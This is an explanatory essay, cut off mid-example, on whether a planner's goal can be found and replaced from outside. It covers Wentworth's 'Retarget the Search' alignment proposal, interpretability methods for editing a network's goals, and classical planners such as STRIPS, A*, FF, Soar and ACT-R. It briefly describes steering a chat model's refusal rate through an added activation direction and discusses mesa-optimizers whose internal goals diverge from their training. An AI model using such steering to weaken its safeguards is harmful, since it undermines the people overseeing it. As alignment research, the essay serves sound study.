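# Can the goal inside a planning system be found and replaced from outside?

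## What it would mean to replace a planner's goal

A planning system is a program that chooses what to do by working out where its possible actions lead. Satellite navigation works this way, as do game-playing programs and some robots. Every such system has a goal, which is the outcome its choices serve. Can someone outside the system replace that goal and leave the rest of the system unchanged, so that it plans for the new one?

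A route planner's goal can be found and replaced from outside. The program has a map of roads, a search procedure that compares routes, and a destination. If the driver changes the destination from Portland to Seattle, the same procedure searches the same map and returns a route to Seattle. The driver can do this without knowing which search procedure the program uses. The destination field is a goal slot, meaning a single, separable place whose content determines which goal the system pursues. Retargeting a system means changing its goal by editing its internals while leaving its other abilities intact.

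The route planner has a goal slot because a programmer put one there, but nobody writes one into a neural network. A network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. It takes in numbers describing the situation, such as the pixels of a game screen. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights and passes the results on, and the last layer produces a score for each available action. The numbers in between are called activations, and they last only while the network is processing that input. In training by reward, the weights start out random, so the behaviour does too. A separate program gives a number, the reward, whenever something desirable happens, such as reaching the exit of a maze. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make well-rewarded actions more likely, and repeats this many times. The result is a policy, a rule that turns situations into actions.

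The training program uses a reward outside the network to adjust the weights, and the finished policy need not contain a copy of that reward. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." They add that two models with identical behaviour can run on radically different computations. For example, one maze-solver might store a target and search for a path to it, while another might consist of many learned reactions to particular kinds of corner. An observer could not tell them apart on familiar mazes, but only the first has a stored target to replace.

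### Wentworth's proposal

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that if trained systems do contain something like a destination field, people should simply use it. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. Wentworth set out the idea in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search", and it has three steps:

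1. Find the system's own internal concept of whatever people want it to pursue. Wentworth's candidates include human values, the user's intention, and corrigibility, which is roughly a disposition to accept correction.
2. Find the internal process that searches for plans.
3. Connect them, by rewiring the search or setting its input so that it now aims at that concept.

In the route planner's terms, someone looks up the right city in the machine's own gazetteer and enters it in the destination field.

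The plan requires the system to have a usable concept of the target and a search process that accepts different goals. Wentworth expects the first because of what he calls natural abstraction, the idea that many different minds trained in the same world end up with much the same concepts. His usual example is a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules scramble the details so quickly that anyone predicting the gas a little later, human or machine, can use only its energy, volume and number of particles. "What the user intends" may not be as natural a quantity as the energy of a gas.

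Wentworth thought engineers would probably have to compose the target in the system's internal language rather than pick it from a list of ready-made concepts. They would probably also have to repeat the edit during training, while the search was still half-formed. Some targets may be hard to express at all, though he guessed that user intention would be easier than human values. The method would remove the inner alignment problem, the risk that the goal inside the system differs from the one its training was meant to instil, but people would still have to choose the right target, which is the outer alignment problem. He did not think the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a near miss could be fatal.

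His fuller statement, *The Plan* (2023), discusses the difficulty of the concept step at length. The existing technique ROME could rewrite individual facts in a language model through a small change to its weights, but Wentworth judged that it did not work very robustly. The pieces of network that researchers identified as concepts kept turning out to have several meanings at once. He attributed this to researchers measuring whatever is convenient, such as single neurons or directions in the space of activations, and then assuming that the network's concepts come in those units.

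### Why a trained system might accept many goals

The search step matters more here, because a goal can be replaced only if the search takes one as input. Wentworth defended the assumption that such a search exists in a follow-up essay, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022). He defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in any of a fairly broad range of goals and returns a plan for reaching it. Humans seem to have one. His example is a colleague, Benito, whose job has included housing thirteen people at two days' notice, shipping books abroad in time for Christmas and calming the neighbours during a party. Benito did most of these things only once, with no chance to practise.

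Wentworth argues that training would produce a search procedure that accepts any goal, even in a machine that only ever serves one, because hard problems break up into smaller ones. To get from Los Angeles to Seattle, a planner first looks for ways to reach San Francisco or Sacramento, and each of those is a route problem with its own endpoint. A procedure that accepts any endpoint can handle them all by calling itself with different inputs. On this argument, a capable system has to keep retargeting its own search to do its ordinary work, and an outsider who wants to change the goal would be using a mechanism the system already uses constantly.

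Wentworth also argues that training tends to find solutions that take up few parameters, and that one reusable procedure takes up fewer than a large stock of special-purpose ones. He borrows this argument from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which introduced the term mesa-optimizer for a trained system that itself searches for actions serving some internal goal. The paper suggests that the weights can store a way of looking for good responses instead of a good response to every situation. In the comments, Thane Ruthenis gave another reason, which Wentworth agreed he had left out. Agents in the real world keep running into new circumstances that no memorised response covers, so if failure is fatal, only fairly general problem-solvers survive.

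These arguments about what training ought to produce are open to challenge. Ivan Vendrov, replying to the same essay, thought the compactness argument was wrong for current methods, because standard training favours small weights rather than short descriptions. If large networks were really compact procedures, it should be possible to shrink a language model like GPT-3 by a factor of ten or a hundred, but in practice performance dropped sharply after about a factor of two. Vendrov found the argument from subproblems stronger, but only for recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves and can run the same step repeatedly. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, make a single pass through their layers for each word. That objection has weakened somewhat, since language models now write out long intermediate reasoning and read it back, which is a kind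 of loop. Vendrov still came away more inclined than before to expect learned search.

The subproblem argument also complicates replacing the goal, because if the search receives a new goal every time it runs, an editor has to choose which one to overwrite. Overwriting all of them would break the planner, which could no longer look for a route to Sacramento on the way to Seattle. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raised this problem in the comments on the original proposal, and Wentworth replied that the edit should change only the "outermost call", the one that starts all the others. Shah agreed that a trained system could be built that way, but still expected real systems to be tuned to the domains they were trained on, with search in a minor role. Shah also raised the older objection that the shortcuts that make a search fast may suit only the goal it was built for. Anyone who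 finds something goal-like inside a network therefore has to establish what level it belongs to, since it may be one of many temporary subgoals.

Wentworth's end-of-2025 edition of *The Plan* states that the plan has changed little in recent years, and its last step is still to "Retarget the Search". He calls it a median plan among many possible ones. The case for a retargetable search has not changed since 2022. The progress he reports is on the theory of concepts, and even there he describes how networks represent the structure of the world as a wide-open question.

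### Minds without a slot

Nate Soares has long held that the hard part of alignment is pointing a powerful AI at anything at all. Soares has disowned the view, sometimes attributed to Soares because of this, that every AI has a goal slot and alignment means putting the right goal in it. A practical AI need not be organised around a single goal, and Soares expects the first artificial minds to be a tangle of mechanisms with no separate goal for the rest to serve. What such a mind ends up pursuing would depend on how it settles the tensions among its parts over time. Soares thinks a much more advanced system would eventually organise itself around one goal, but by then it would not let anyone edit it. If Soares is right, AI systems would have no separate goal to replace during the period when people could still edit them.

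Commenters on Wentworth's 2025 update had a similar dispute, this time about people. One conceded that with enough neuroscience one might edit a human to work on an arbitrary mathematical problem for ten minutes. But the person's ordinary values would then return, the commenter argued, because they are spread across habits, principles and drives all over the mind, so short-term redirection is not evidence of an "ultimate goal slot". Another commenter replied that people can imagine what they would do if they had quite different goals, and that the resulting plans are not much worse than the ones they make for themselves. So the capacity to plan seems nearly independent of the goals it normally serves, at least over short periods, and an edit that kept it directed at a different goal would achieve a good deal.

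The sceptic then imagined a mathematician alone on an island for fifty years, edited on the first day to care about one open problem in number theory. Sooner or later this person asks, "why am I working on this?" Removing the ability to ask that would make the mathematician worse at mathematics, because the same ability picks out the side questions and special cases that lead to a proof. After some hours of thought, the sceptic was only slightly more hopeful about long-term edits than before. None of this is evidence about machines, but it suggests that an edit that looks successful could fail because the old goal returns, or because the goal is so closely tied to the skill that changing one damages the other.

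A more basic obstacle is that nobody is sure what to look for. The usual definition of an optimizer requires an objective that is "explicitly represented within the system". *Searching for Search*, an essay on looking for search processes in networks, says that some algorithms are clearly search, but that when we try to describe the general class, "we don't even know what 'search' is". A researcher who finds no planner in a network may have been looking for the wrong kind of structure.

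### Reading and editing a network

Unlike neuroscientists, researchers who study artificial networks can record every activation and overwrite any of them while the network runs. Most experiments on trained networks use some combination of four techniques.

A probe is a small model trained to extract one piece of information from a network's activations. For example, researchers can run a maze-solving network on several thousand mazes, record the activations h at some layer, and fit weights W and an offset b so that Wh + b gives the position of the exit. If the formula also works on new mazes, the activations contain the exit's position. But Barez and colleagues stress that a successful probe does not show that later layers use this information, and that a complex enough probe can compute the answer itself. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes and compare each one with a probe of the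 same design fitted to random labels.

Researchers test whether a network depends on certain activations by ablating them, which means setting them to zero or to their average value, and observing how the network's behavior changes. If the maze-solver then wanders about, it depended on those activations. If it behaves as before, the result is harder to interpret, because large networks often hold the same information in several places and the network may be using another copy.

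Activation patching replaces some of a network's activations with ones from another run. The researcher runs the network on maze A and on maze B, then runs it on A again while pasting in some of the activations recorded from B. The effect of the patch is M(normal run) − M(patched run), where M is any numerical score of the behaviour, such as how strongly the network favours turning left. If the network now moves through maze A towards the spot where the exit was in B, the pasted activations carry the exit's position in a form that the rest of the network uses. This is much stronger evidence than a probe can give. However, a patch can only insert a state that the network has already produced on some other input, which limits its use for creating new goals.

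Researchers can also add a steering vector to a network's activations instead of copying them. They average the activations over two contrasting sets of inputs, subtract one average from the other to get a direction v, and add a multiple of v while the network runs, so that h becomes h + αv. In the best-known example, described by Barez and colleagues, researchers compared a chat model's activations on requests it refused with those on requests it fulfilled, and found that adding or removing the difference strongly changed how often it refused. Barez and colleagues also warn that steering is brittle, because a direction found on one kind of input may fail on another, and that it may work through several pathways at once. The refusal example also leaves open whether steering can replace a planner's goal, because it changed the strength of a tendency rather than an outcome that the model plans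 towards.

Researchers rarely find every component responsible for a behaviour. Barez and colleagues estimate that the components researchers do identify typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour. The unexplained remainder is large enough that a second copy of a goal could go undetected.

### Five questions, and how to tell a goal from a belief or a plan

Claims that someone has changed a system's goal vary a great deal in strength, and five questions help to sort them:

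1. Can the goal be located?
2. Does editing it change behaviour?
3. Does this work for goals the system never had?
4. Does competence survive?
5. Does the old goal still pull?

The nine cases below answer these five questions as they come up rather than one by one, because few of the experimenters set out to test all five. The third question is the easiest to overlook. A network that has learned to fetch either a key or a coin may contain only a switch between two sets of habits. Flipping that switch looks exactly like retargeting unless the test includes a new target, such as a hammer, which the switch can't select.

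A change in behaviour need not come from a change of goal. Suppose a warehouse robot's job is to fetch a red box from shelf 4, and an engineer wants it to go to shelf 9, which holds a blue box. The engineer could change the goal by replacing "red box" with "blue box", change a belief by overwriting the robot's record of where the red box is, or change only the plan by overwriting the path it has computed. In all three cases the robot sets off for shelf 9, and its first minute of movement would not show which change the engineer had made.

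The robots behave differently when something unexpected happens. If the aisle is blocked, the robot with the altered plan computes a new path back to shelf 4. If the aisle is clear, the robot with the altered belief reaches shelf 9, sees no red box, and starts looking for one. Only the robot with the altered goal picks up the blue box, and only that robot would go to shelf 2 if somebody moved the blue box there.

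Editing beliefs is much better established than editing goals. The ROME method can alter a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and one reader of Wentworth's proposal asked whether a search might be editable in the same way. But if the altered model booked a flight to Rome to visit the Eiffel Tower, it would have a new belief about where the tower is and the same goal of visiting it.

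In a trained network, goals can be hard to distinguish from beliefs, even in principle. If a network has only been rewarded for reaching cheese, it may not represent "the thing to reach" separately from where the cheese is. This may be true of the network in the best-known maze-solving experiment. Overwriting the cheese's represented location would let a researcher send such a network to any square, but would not let them make it look for something other than cheese.

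## STRIPS and A*: a written goal and a search tuned to it

The planners that researchers built around 1970 work much like the route planner with its destination field. The user writes the goal as a logical formula, and the program keeps that formula apart from its knowledge of what actions do. Classical planning, the branch of AI that grew out of these programs, still defines its problems this way. Shivashankar, Kuter and colleagues (2012), in *A Hierarchical Goal-Based Formalism and Algorithm for Single-Agent Planning*, give the standard definition, in which a problem has three parts:

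P = (D, s₀, G)

D is the domain, which lists the available actions and what they do. s₀ is the initial state, where a state is a finite set of facts, such as "robot at a" and "box B at b". G is the goal formula, a set of facts that must be true or false at the end.

The domain describes actions through operators, which are templates with preconditions and effects. For example, the action goto(a, c) moves a robot from place a to place c. Its precondition is "robot at a". Its effects are to add "robot at c" to the state and remove "robot at a". In general, performing an action α in state s produces the state

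γ(s, α) = (s − eff⁻(α)) ∪ eff⁺(α)

where eff⁻(α) is the set of facts the action removes and eff⁺(α) the set it adds. A plan is a sequence of actions. It solves the problem if every action's preconditions hold when its turn comes, and G holds in the final state.

A planner is sound if every plan it returns is a solution in this sense. The simplest sound planner tries sequences of actions, shortest first. For each one, it computes the resulting states and checks whether every action's preconditions hold and whether the last state satisfies G. It returns a plan only if both checks succeed, whatever G contains. If someone replaces "box B at k" with "box C at k", the planner runs the same checks with the new formula, so any plan it returns is valid for the new goal, even if nobody had that goal in mind when writing the program.

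Soundness guarantees only that a plan is valid according to the domain description, so a robot with a wrong map can still fail. A sound planner may also take far too long to find a plan. Hoffmann and Nebel (2011) point out in *The FF Planning System* that even the simplest form of classical planning is PSPACE-complete, so nobody expects an efficient general method for it. Practical planners therefore need guidance about what to try first, and this guidance can depend on the goal.

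### Replacing the goal in STRIPS

*STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) describes the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, a planner for a robot that drives around and pushes boxes. Nilsson and Fikes were still programming it when they wrote the paper, so the paper describes a design, not a finished program. STRIPS holds the state of the world and the goal as statements in first-order logic, a formal language with variables and symbols for "all" and "some". The task "push a box to place b" becomes (∃u)(BOX(u) ∧ AT(u, b)), meaning that some u is a box and is at b.

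An earlier planner by Cordell Green gave the whole problem to a theorem prover, a program that looks for logical proofs. Nilsson and Fikes objected that this mixed up two searches, one for a sequence of actions and one for a proof that a given state satisfies the goal. STRIPS uses the theorem prover only to reason about one state at a time, for example to check whether the goal holds there, and a separate mechanism applies the actions.

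STRIPS chooses actions by means-ends analysis. It compares the current state with the goal and picks an action that would reduce the difference. If the robot cannot perform that action yet, the action's preconditions become a subgoal, which STRIPS treats the same way.

In Nilsson and Fikes's example, the robot is at a, box B is at b and box C is at c. The goal is for B to be at k and for C to be somewhere other than c. There are two operators. goto(x, y) moves the robot from x to y, and push(u, x, y) moves both the robot and an object u from x to y, provided both are at x. The search runs as follows:

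1. STRIPS tries to prove that the goal already holds, and fails. The unfinished part of the proof serves as the difference. Two kinds of push could help: pushing C somewhere, or pushing B to k. Nilsson and Fikes follow the first.
2. To push C, the robot has to be at c. This becomes a subgoal, and goto(a, c) achieves it.
3. STRIPS applies the push to C but leaves the destination open, as an unknown place y.
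4. It returns to the original goal, where the remaining difference is that B is not at k. To push B there, the robot has to be at b. The robot is now at y, so STRIPS sets y to b.
5. It applies push(B, b, k), and the theorem prover confirms that the goal holds.

The finished plan is goto(a, c), push(C, c, b), push(B, b, k). C ends up at b because the robot had to get to B anyway, and pushing C there saved it a trip.

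Now suppose someone replaces the goal with "C at k". STRIPS again fails to prove it in the initial state. This time the difference is C's position, and the only relevant action is pushing C to k. That requires the robot to be at c, so the plan is goto(a, c), push(C, c, k). Only the formula had to change, because STRIPS uses the goal to work out the differences and finds relevant actions by comparing those differences with the facts each operator can add.

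For some goals the editor would have to change the domain too. If the new goal is "C is red", the domain needs an operator that changes colours. The goal formula can't directly express "get B to k without ever passing through c", because it describes only the final state. The editor could get round this by changing the domain so that every action that takes the robot to c adds a fact such as "robot has visited c", and then requiring in the goal that this fact be false.

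STRIPS also illustrates the problem of nested subgoals in a program whose structure is known. Each node in its search tree holds a state and a list of goals, with the current subgoal first and the main goal last. An editor looking for Wentworth's "outermost call" can take the last entry. Once the search has started, though, every node has its own list, with subgoals that came from the old goal. Changing only the last entries could leave the robot pushing C out of the way for no reason before it turned to the new task. The resulting plan would still be valid, but restarting the search would be cleaner.

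STRIPS inherited means-ends analysis from the General Problem Solver (GPS), a program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon. Besides a goal, GPS needed a table connecting each kind of difference between the current state and the goal with the operators that might reduce it. The University of Texas at Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, a short description of the program, lists this table separately from the goal state. A table with an entry for objects in the wrong place will work for any goal about places. But if someone switches to a goal about colour and the table has no entry for colour, GPS can't use the table to find a painting operator, even if the program has one. The table is an early example of guidance that is separate from the goal and may need to change with it.

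### A* and the seven squares

The guidance in A* depends much more closely on the goal. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced this algorithm for finding the cheapest route through a network of states. It ranks each state n by

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the best route found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is the heuristic, an estimate of the remaining cost from n to the goal. For road travel, h could be the straight-line distance to the destination city.

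A* keeps a list of open states, which it has reached but not yet examined. At each step it selects the open state with the lowest f, preferring a goal state if there is a tie. If the selected state is a goal, the algorithm stops. Otherwise it expands the state by generating the neighbouring states, computing f for each and adding them to the list. So the goal affects both when A* stops, through the goal test, and which states it expands, through the heuristic.

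Someone who changes only the goal test leaves the other half of the goal behind. Imagine seven squares in a line, numbered 1 to 7, where each move to a neighbouring square costs 1. The search starts at square 4. The old goal was square 7, so the programmer used the heuristic h(n) = 7 − n. Then someone changes the goal test to square 1 and leaves the heuristic alone. A* selects the squares in this order:

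| Order | Square | Cost so far, g | Old heuristic, h | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 7 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The search goes as far as the old goal, which no longer counts as the goal, before it tries the other direction. It selects all seven squares, including the new goal. With the correct heuristic, h(n) = n − 1, it selects only 4, 3, 2 and 1. Even having no heuristic is better than keeping the old one. If h is 0 everywhere, A* searches evenly in both directions and selects six squares, because it reaches square 1 before it has to select square 7.

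A few extra squares hardly matter, but most planning problems branch. If every state leads to ten new ones, there are ten billion sequences of ten moves, and a search guided by a misleading heuristic can run out of time.

The swap also removes a guarantee. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that A* finds a shortest path if h never overestimates the remaining distance. At square 1 the old heuristic still gives 6, while the true remaining distance is 0. This doesn't lengthen the path on a line, where there is only one route from 4 to 1. On a map with many routes, A* would still find the shortest one if the old heuristic were consistent, meaning that its values at two places never differ by more than the travel distance between them. A* has then found the shortest route to each place by the time it selects it, whatever the goal. Straight-line distance to the old goal is consistent. A hand-tuned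 or learned estimate might not be, and then A* could return a longer route as well as take more time to find it.

A simpler agent, which doesn't search and just moves to whichever neighbouring square has the lower h, does much worse. With the old heuristic it goes from 4 to 5, 6 and 7 and stays there, never reaching square 1. Changing the number in its goal field makes no difference, because it doesn't read that field when it chooses a move, so the heuristic is effectively its goal.

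Many real systems fall between these two, because they search for a limited time and then act on their best guess. If A* had to stop after four selections in the example above, it would have looked only at squares 4 to 7. Square 7 would have the lowest h, so a system that acted on that would head for the old goal even though its goal test was correct.

### Heuristics computed from the goal

The old heuristic failed because the programmer had worked it out for square 7 and stored the result. Hoffmann and Nebel's planner FF instead computes its heuristic from the goal formula, and recomputes it for every state it evaluates. FF was the most successful fully automatic planner at the AIPS-2000 competition.

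It does this by solving a relaxed, easier version of the problem, in which actions add facts but never remove any. A robot that drives from a to c is then at both places. FF starts with the facts in the current state, adds every fact that the applicable actions could make true, and repeats this until all the goal facts have appeared. It then works backwards. For each goal fact, it picks an action that produces it, then an action for each of that action's missing preconditions, and so on back to the current state. The heuristic value is the number of actions picked. Because no action can undo another, FF never has to revise a choice, and Hoffmann and Nebel prove that the time this takes grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

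In their small example, the goals are two facts, G₁ and G₂. A separate action produces each goal, and both actions require a third fact, P, which takes another action to produce. FF's relaxed plan has three actions, which is also the true number needed. HSP, an earlier planner that used the same relaxation, estimated the number of actions for each goal separately, so it counted P's action twice and got four. If the user drops G₂ from the goal, FF's estimate becomes two without anyone editing the heuristic.

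FF would handle the seven squares easily. In the relaxed problem, a robot at square 4 can be at 3, 4 and 5 after one step, at 2 to 6 after two, and at 1 to 7 after three. If the goal formula is "robot at 1", the relaxed plan has three moves from square 4, two from square 3, and four from square 5. FF therefore gets the same values as h(n) = n − 1 from the formula and the list of possible moves.

It does keep some information between these calculations. Before searching, it builds a graph that links every action to its preconditions and effects, and it uses this graph for each new estimate. The graph describes the environment, and most of it would be just as useful for another goal. Later planners reused the approach. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) describes Fast Downward, which has its own version of the FF heuristic, also computed from a relaxed plan between the current state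 and the goal.

FF has to recompute the heuristic for a new goal because its main search stops when the heuristic value, h, reaches 0. From each state, the search looks for the nearest state with a lower h, moves there and repeats. This is safe as long as h is 0 exactly when the goal holds. If someone changed the goal formula to square 1 but attached a stored heuristic for square 7, the search would return a plan for reaching square 7 and treat it as a success, so the planner would no longer be sound.

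Stored estimates can also cause a planner to miss a solution. In Metric-FF, an extension of FF to problems with numerical quantities, a state with no relaxed plan gets an infinite heuristic value. *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) explains that the planner can safely discard such a state because the goal is unreachable from it. But a state can be a dead end for one goal and not for another. Suppose there is a drop between squares 2 and 1, so that the robot can get down to square 1 but not back up. For the old goal, square 1 is a dead end. If the goal changed to square 1 and the planner still treated that square as a dead end, it would discard the state it was looking for and might report that no plan exists.

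FF shows that a program can generate useful heuristics for many different goals, but not that it can do so for every goal. Hoffmann and Nebel developed FF by testing it on standard planning problems, and they acknowledge that this biased the design towards those problems. Almost all of those problems turned out to have a fairly simple structure, in which a plan, though perhaps not the shortest, can be found in polynomial time. On harder problems, the relaxation can leave out what makes them hard.

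### Would a retargeted search need a new heuristic?

Shah raised an objection about goal-specific shortcuts in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. A system that can perform 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and then most of its competence lies in whatever produced those candidates. If the system uses something like A*, an editor would have to change the heuristic as well as the goal. Shah thought it very unclear how anyone would do that, even with a perfect description of the new goal, because A* heuristics are "incredibly specific to the setting and goal". More powerful systems would presumably need even more specialised heuristics.

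Another commenter made a similar argument about Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Stockfish combines a search, which could in principle serve other goals, with heuristics that are only good for winning. The commenter imagined changing its goal to maximising the largest number of pawns it ever has. That goal is trivial, since each player starts with eight pawns and can never gain one, so a better test would be to have as many pawns as possible after forty moves. Stockfish's estimate of who is winning, which modern engines learn from data, would be little help, because a player can reach an excellent position by giving up three pawns for an attack on the king.

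The same is true of stored endgames. According to a University of Vermont page on chess engines, programs estimate the value of middlegame positions but can look up some endgames in a database. The database records which positions lead to a win, a draw or a loss with best play. The rules of chess would stay the same under the new goal, but someone would have to recompute the whole database.

The commenter expected that finding equally good heuristics for a new goal would probably take a separate learning process. They also expected a large loss of speed without those heuristics, because good heuristics tend to multiply the speed of a search. For example, sorting a list by trying random orders takes exponentially longer than using an efficient algorithm. So an edited system might actually pursue its new goal and still lose to an unedited competitor.

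Wentworth replied to Shah that heuristics don't have to be tied to one goal. In a maze, for example, the shortest path between two points would be a straight line if there were no walls, and the length of that line is a usable heuristic for the real maze, whatever the start and destination. He expected trained systems either to generate heuristics inside the search or to draw on a standard library of general ones. He argued that many useful heuristics reflect the environment more than the goal. Someone short of time does well to check their calendar for a free slot first, whether they are planning a meeting or a trip to the cinema.

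FF supports the first half of this reply, since it is a working program that generates its own heuristics. The second half needs qualifying, because straight-line distance works for any destination but still has to be measured to a particular one. On the seven squares, the general heuristic is h(n, t) = |n − t|, where n is a square and t is the target. One edit changes both the heuristic and the goal test if they read t from the same place. If each has its own copy, the editor has to find both, and missing one makes the search go to square 7 first again.

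Shah accepted that the efficiency argument did not clearly apply to a system whose general search routine made its own heuristics. But Shah had also asked why, if a system's search only ever served one goal, training would not fill it with shortcuts for that goal. Wentworth answered with his argument from subproblems.

He largely accepted the Stockfish argument for specialised systems, but replied that these would not be the general-purpose AI systems that pose most of the danger. Another commenter added that an edited system might pursue its new goal less efficiently and still do well enough. The original critic was unconvinced because even general intelligences are much better at some goals than others. People could devote themselves to building large cubes of iron, but they have had far more practice at seeking status.

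Stockfish seems to me the harder case for Wentworth. Relaxation works best when ignoring a constraint leaves the problem roughly intact, and ignoring the opponent's replies leaves little of a chess problem.

A trained network's goal is easier to replace if the guidance it learns takes the goal as an input, like |n − t|, than if it has one goal built in, like 7 − n. If every training problem has its goal at square 7, the two formulas give identical answers throughout training, so reward alone does not favor |n − t|, the one an editor could use.

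## Soar and ACT-R: goals held in working memory

STRIPS passes its goal formula to a single search procedure, whereas cognitive architectures divide the work among many small rules, each of which may or may not refer to the goal. A cognitive architecture is a program meant to supply the fixed machinery of a mind, such as its memories and its ways of deciding and learning, to which programmers add knowledge about particular tasks. In *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022), Laird, one of Soar's creators, describes Soar and ACT-R as the two oldest and most widely used. Researchers use Soar mainly to build AI agents and ACT-R mainly to model human behaviour.

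Soar and ACT-R store skills as if-then rules, called productions. These rules act on working memory, which holds symbols describing the current situation, recent conclusions and current goals. When the "if" part of a rule matches the contents of working memory, the rule can fire, and its "then" part changes working memory or sends a command, for example to a robot's motors. A goal in working memory has an effect only through the rules that check for it, so anyone who wants to replace it needs to know where it is and which rules depend on it.

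### ACT-R's goal buffer

ACT-R's working memory is a fixed set of buffers. Each buffer holds one chunk, a small record with named fields. One buffer holds the fact just retrieved from long-term memory, another holds the object the model is looking at, and the goal buffer holds its current goal. The goal buffer is the closest thing in symbolic AI to a literal goal slot. Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (2004), even associate it with a region of the brain, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, though they expect the real arrangement to be more complicated. About every 50 milliseconds of simulated time, ACT-R selects one rule that matches the buffers and fires it.

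The ACT-R tutorial (2011) includes a model that counts from one number to another. Its goal chunk has the type "count-from", with 2 in the start field and 4 in the end field. Long-term memory contains five facts about which number comes next, from "2 follows 1" to "6 follows 5". The model has three rules:

- **Start** sets the current number to the start value and requests the fact about what follows it.
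- **Increment** prints the current number, moves to the next one and requests another fact.
- **Stop** fires when the current number equals the end value. It prints that number and clears the goal buffer.

The model prints 2, 3 and 4. If someone changes the end field to 6, it prints 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The rules don't need to change, because they contain variables instead of particular numbers.

Other edits are less successful. With an end value of 9, the model prints 2 to 5 and gets stuck at 6, because it has no fact about what follows 6. Adding three facts would fix this. With a start value of 4 and an end value of 2, it prints 4 and 5 and gets stuck again, because its rules only count upwards. If the new chunk has a different type, such as "add 3 and 2", none of the rules match and nothing happens. STRIPS would look for actions that could achieve an unfamiliar goal, but an ACT-R model does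 so only if its programmer has written rules for that search. So the goal buffer accepts any chunk, but the model can pursue only the goals its rules cover.

The timing of the edit matters too, because the same chunk records the model's progress. Suppose the model has reached 3 on its way to 4 when someone changes the end value to 2. The stop rule applies only when the current count equals the end value, so the model keeps counting until it runs out of facts. Replacing the whole chunk avoids this, because the start rule then restarts the count.

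Subgoals also make the main goal harder to replace. The goal buffer holds only one chunk, so a rule that sets up a subgoal in a new chunk displaces the main goal. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) explains that ACT-R copies a chunk into long-term memory whenever a buffer is cleared. Models use that memory heavily for intermediate results. An editor who overwrites the goal buffer while it holds a subgoal may change only the subgoal. If a later rule retrieves the unfinished main goal from long-term memory, the old goal returns to the buffer.

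### Soar's states

Soar's working memory is a network of facts connected to a central node called the state. It has no special place for goals, so the programmer decides how to represent them. According to the Soar manual, the programmer can either write a description of the goal into the state and use general rules to compare it with the situation, or build the goal into a rule.

The manual's example program uses the second option. Its task is to stack three blocks, with A on B and B on C. A single rule checks for that arrangement and halts the program, so a search of working memory would not find the goal.

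This hidden goal is still easy to replace by rewriting the halting rule, the only rule that depends on it. The program proposes every legal move, six of them at the start, and picks one at random. Like A* with a heuristic of 0 everywhere, it is slow but works equally well for any arrangement of the blocks.

Most useful agents choose their moves more carefully, so more of their rules depend on the goal. Soar chooses among operators, which are actions such as moving a block. Some rules propose operators, and others compare them by creating preferences, such as "this one is best" or "reject that one". A fixed decision procedure uses these preferences to select one operator, and further rules carry it out.

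Laird gives the example of a robot with a rule that proposes moving forward if the goal is to pick up an object and the robot can see it, is lined up with it, is too far away to reach it and has a clear path. If someone changes the goal to recharging the battery, this rule no longer matches and Soar withdraws the proposal. It also withdraws every inference and preference whose rule has stopped matching, so a single edit to the goal removes many of the old goal's effects. However, changes that an operator made to working memory remain. If an operator had stored a route to the object, a rule for following routes might still use it.

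A rule can also favour the old goal without mentioning it. In *NL2GenSym*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had language models write Soar rules for a puzzle with a 5-litre jug and a 3-litre jug, in which the target amount is an entry in working memory. In one version the target is 1 litre, and the quickest solution fills the small jug first and takes four moves. If the target changes to 4 litres, starting with the small jug takes eight moves, and starting with the large one takes six. A rule that always prefers to fill the small jug first would therefore suit the old target but lead to a slower solution for the new one.

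### Planning when the rules run out

Soar has no separate planning module. It plans when its rules can't settle what to do, a situation it calls an impasse. This happens in three cases:

- No rule proposes an operator.
- Rules propose several operators, but the preferences do not settle which is best.
- Soar has selected an operator, but its rules do not yet carry it out.

Soar responds by creating a substate, a temporary workspace linked to the original state. The same kinds of rules operate there. If several operators are tied, for example, the agent can simulate the result of each one and compare it with the goal. If the rules in the substate also fail to determine what to do next, Soar creates another substate below it. Once Soar can make the original decision, it deletes the substate and everything in it except the results.

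This makes it fairly easy to tell the main goal from temporary ones. If the programmer has written the main goal into memory, it belongs in the top state. Each substate exists only to resolve the impasse above it. Rules in a substate can read the main goal through the link, so if someone edits that goal, planning that relies on the link will use the new one. STRIPS, by contrast, leaves subgoals from the old goal throughout its search tree.

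### Chunking: how a plan becomes a habit

Planning in a substate takes time, so Soar can save the outcome as a new rule. This process is called chunking, although it has nothing to do with ACT-R's chunks. Suppose blocks A and B are both on the table, and working memory contains the goal "A on B". The agent can move A onto B or B onto A, and it has no rule for choosing between them. It learns one as follows:

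1. The two moves are tied, so Soar creates a substate.
2. In the substate, the agent imagines moving A onto B. A rule compares the imagined arrangement with the goal and finds that they match.
3. Another rule creates a preference in the original state for moving A onto B.
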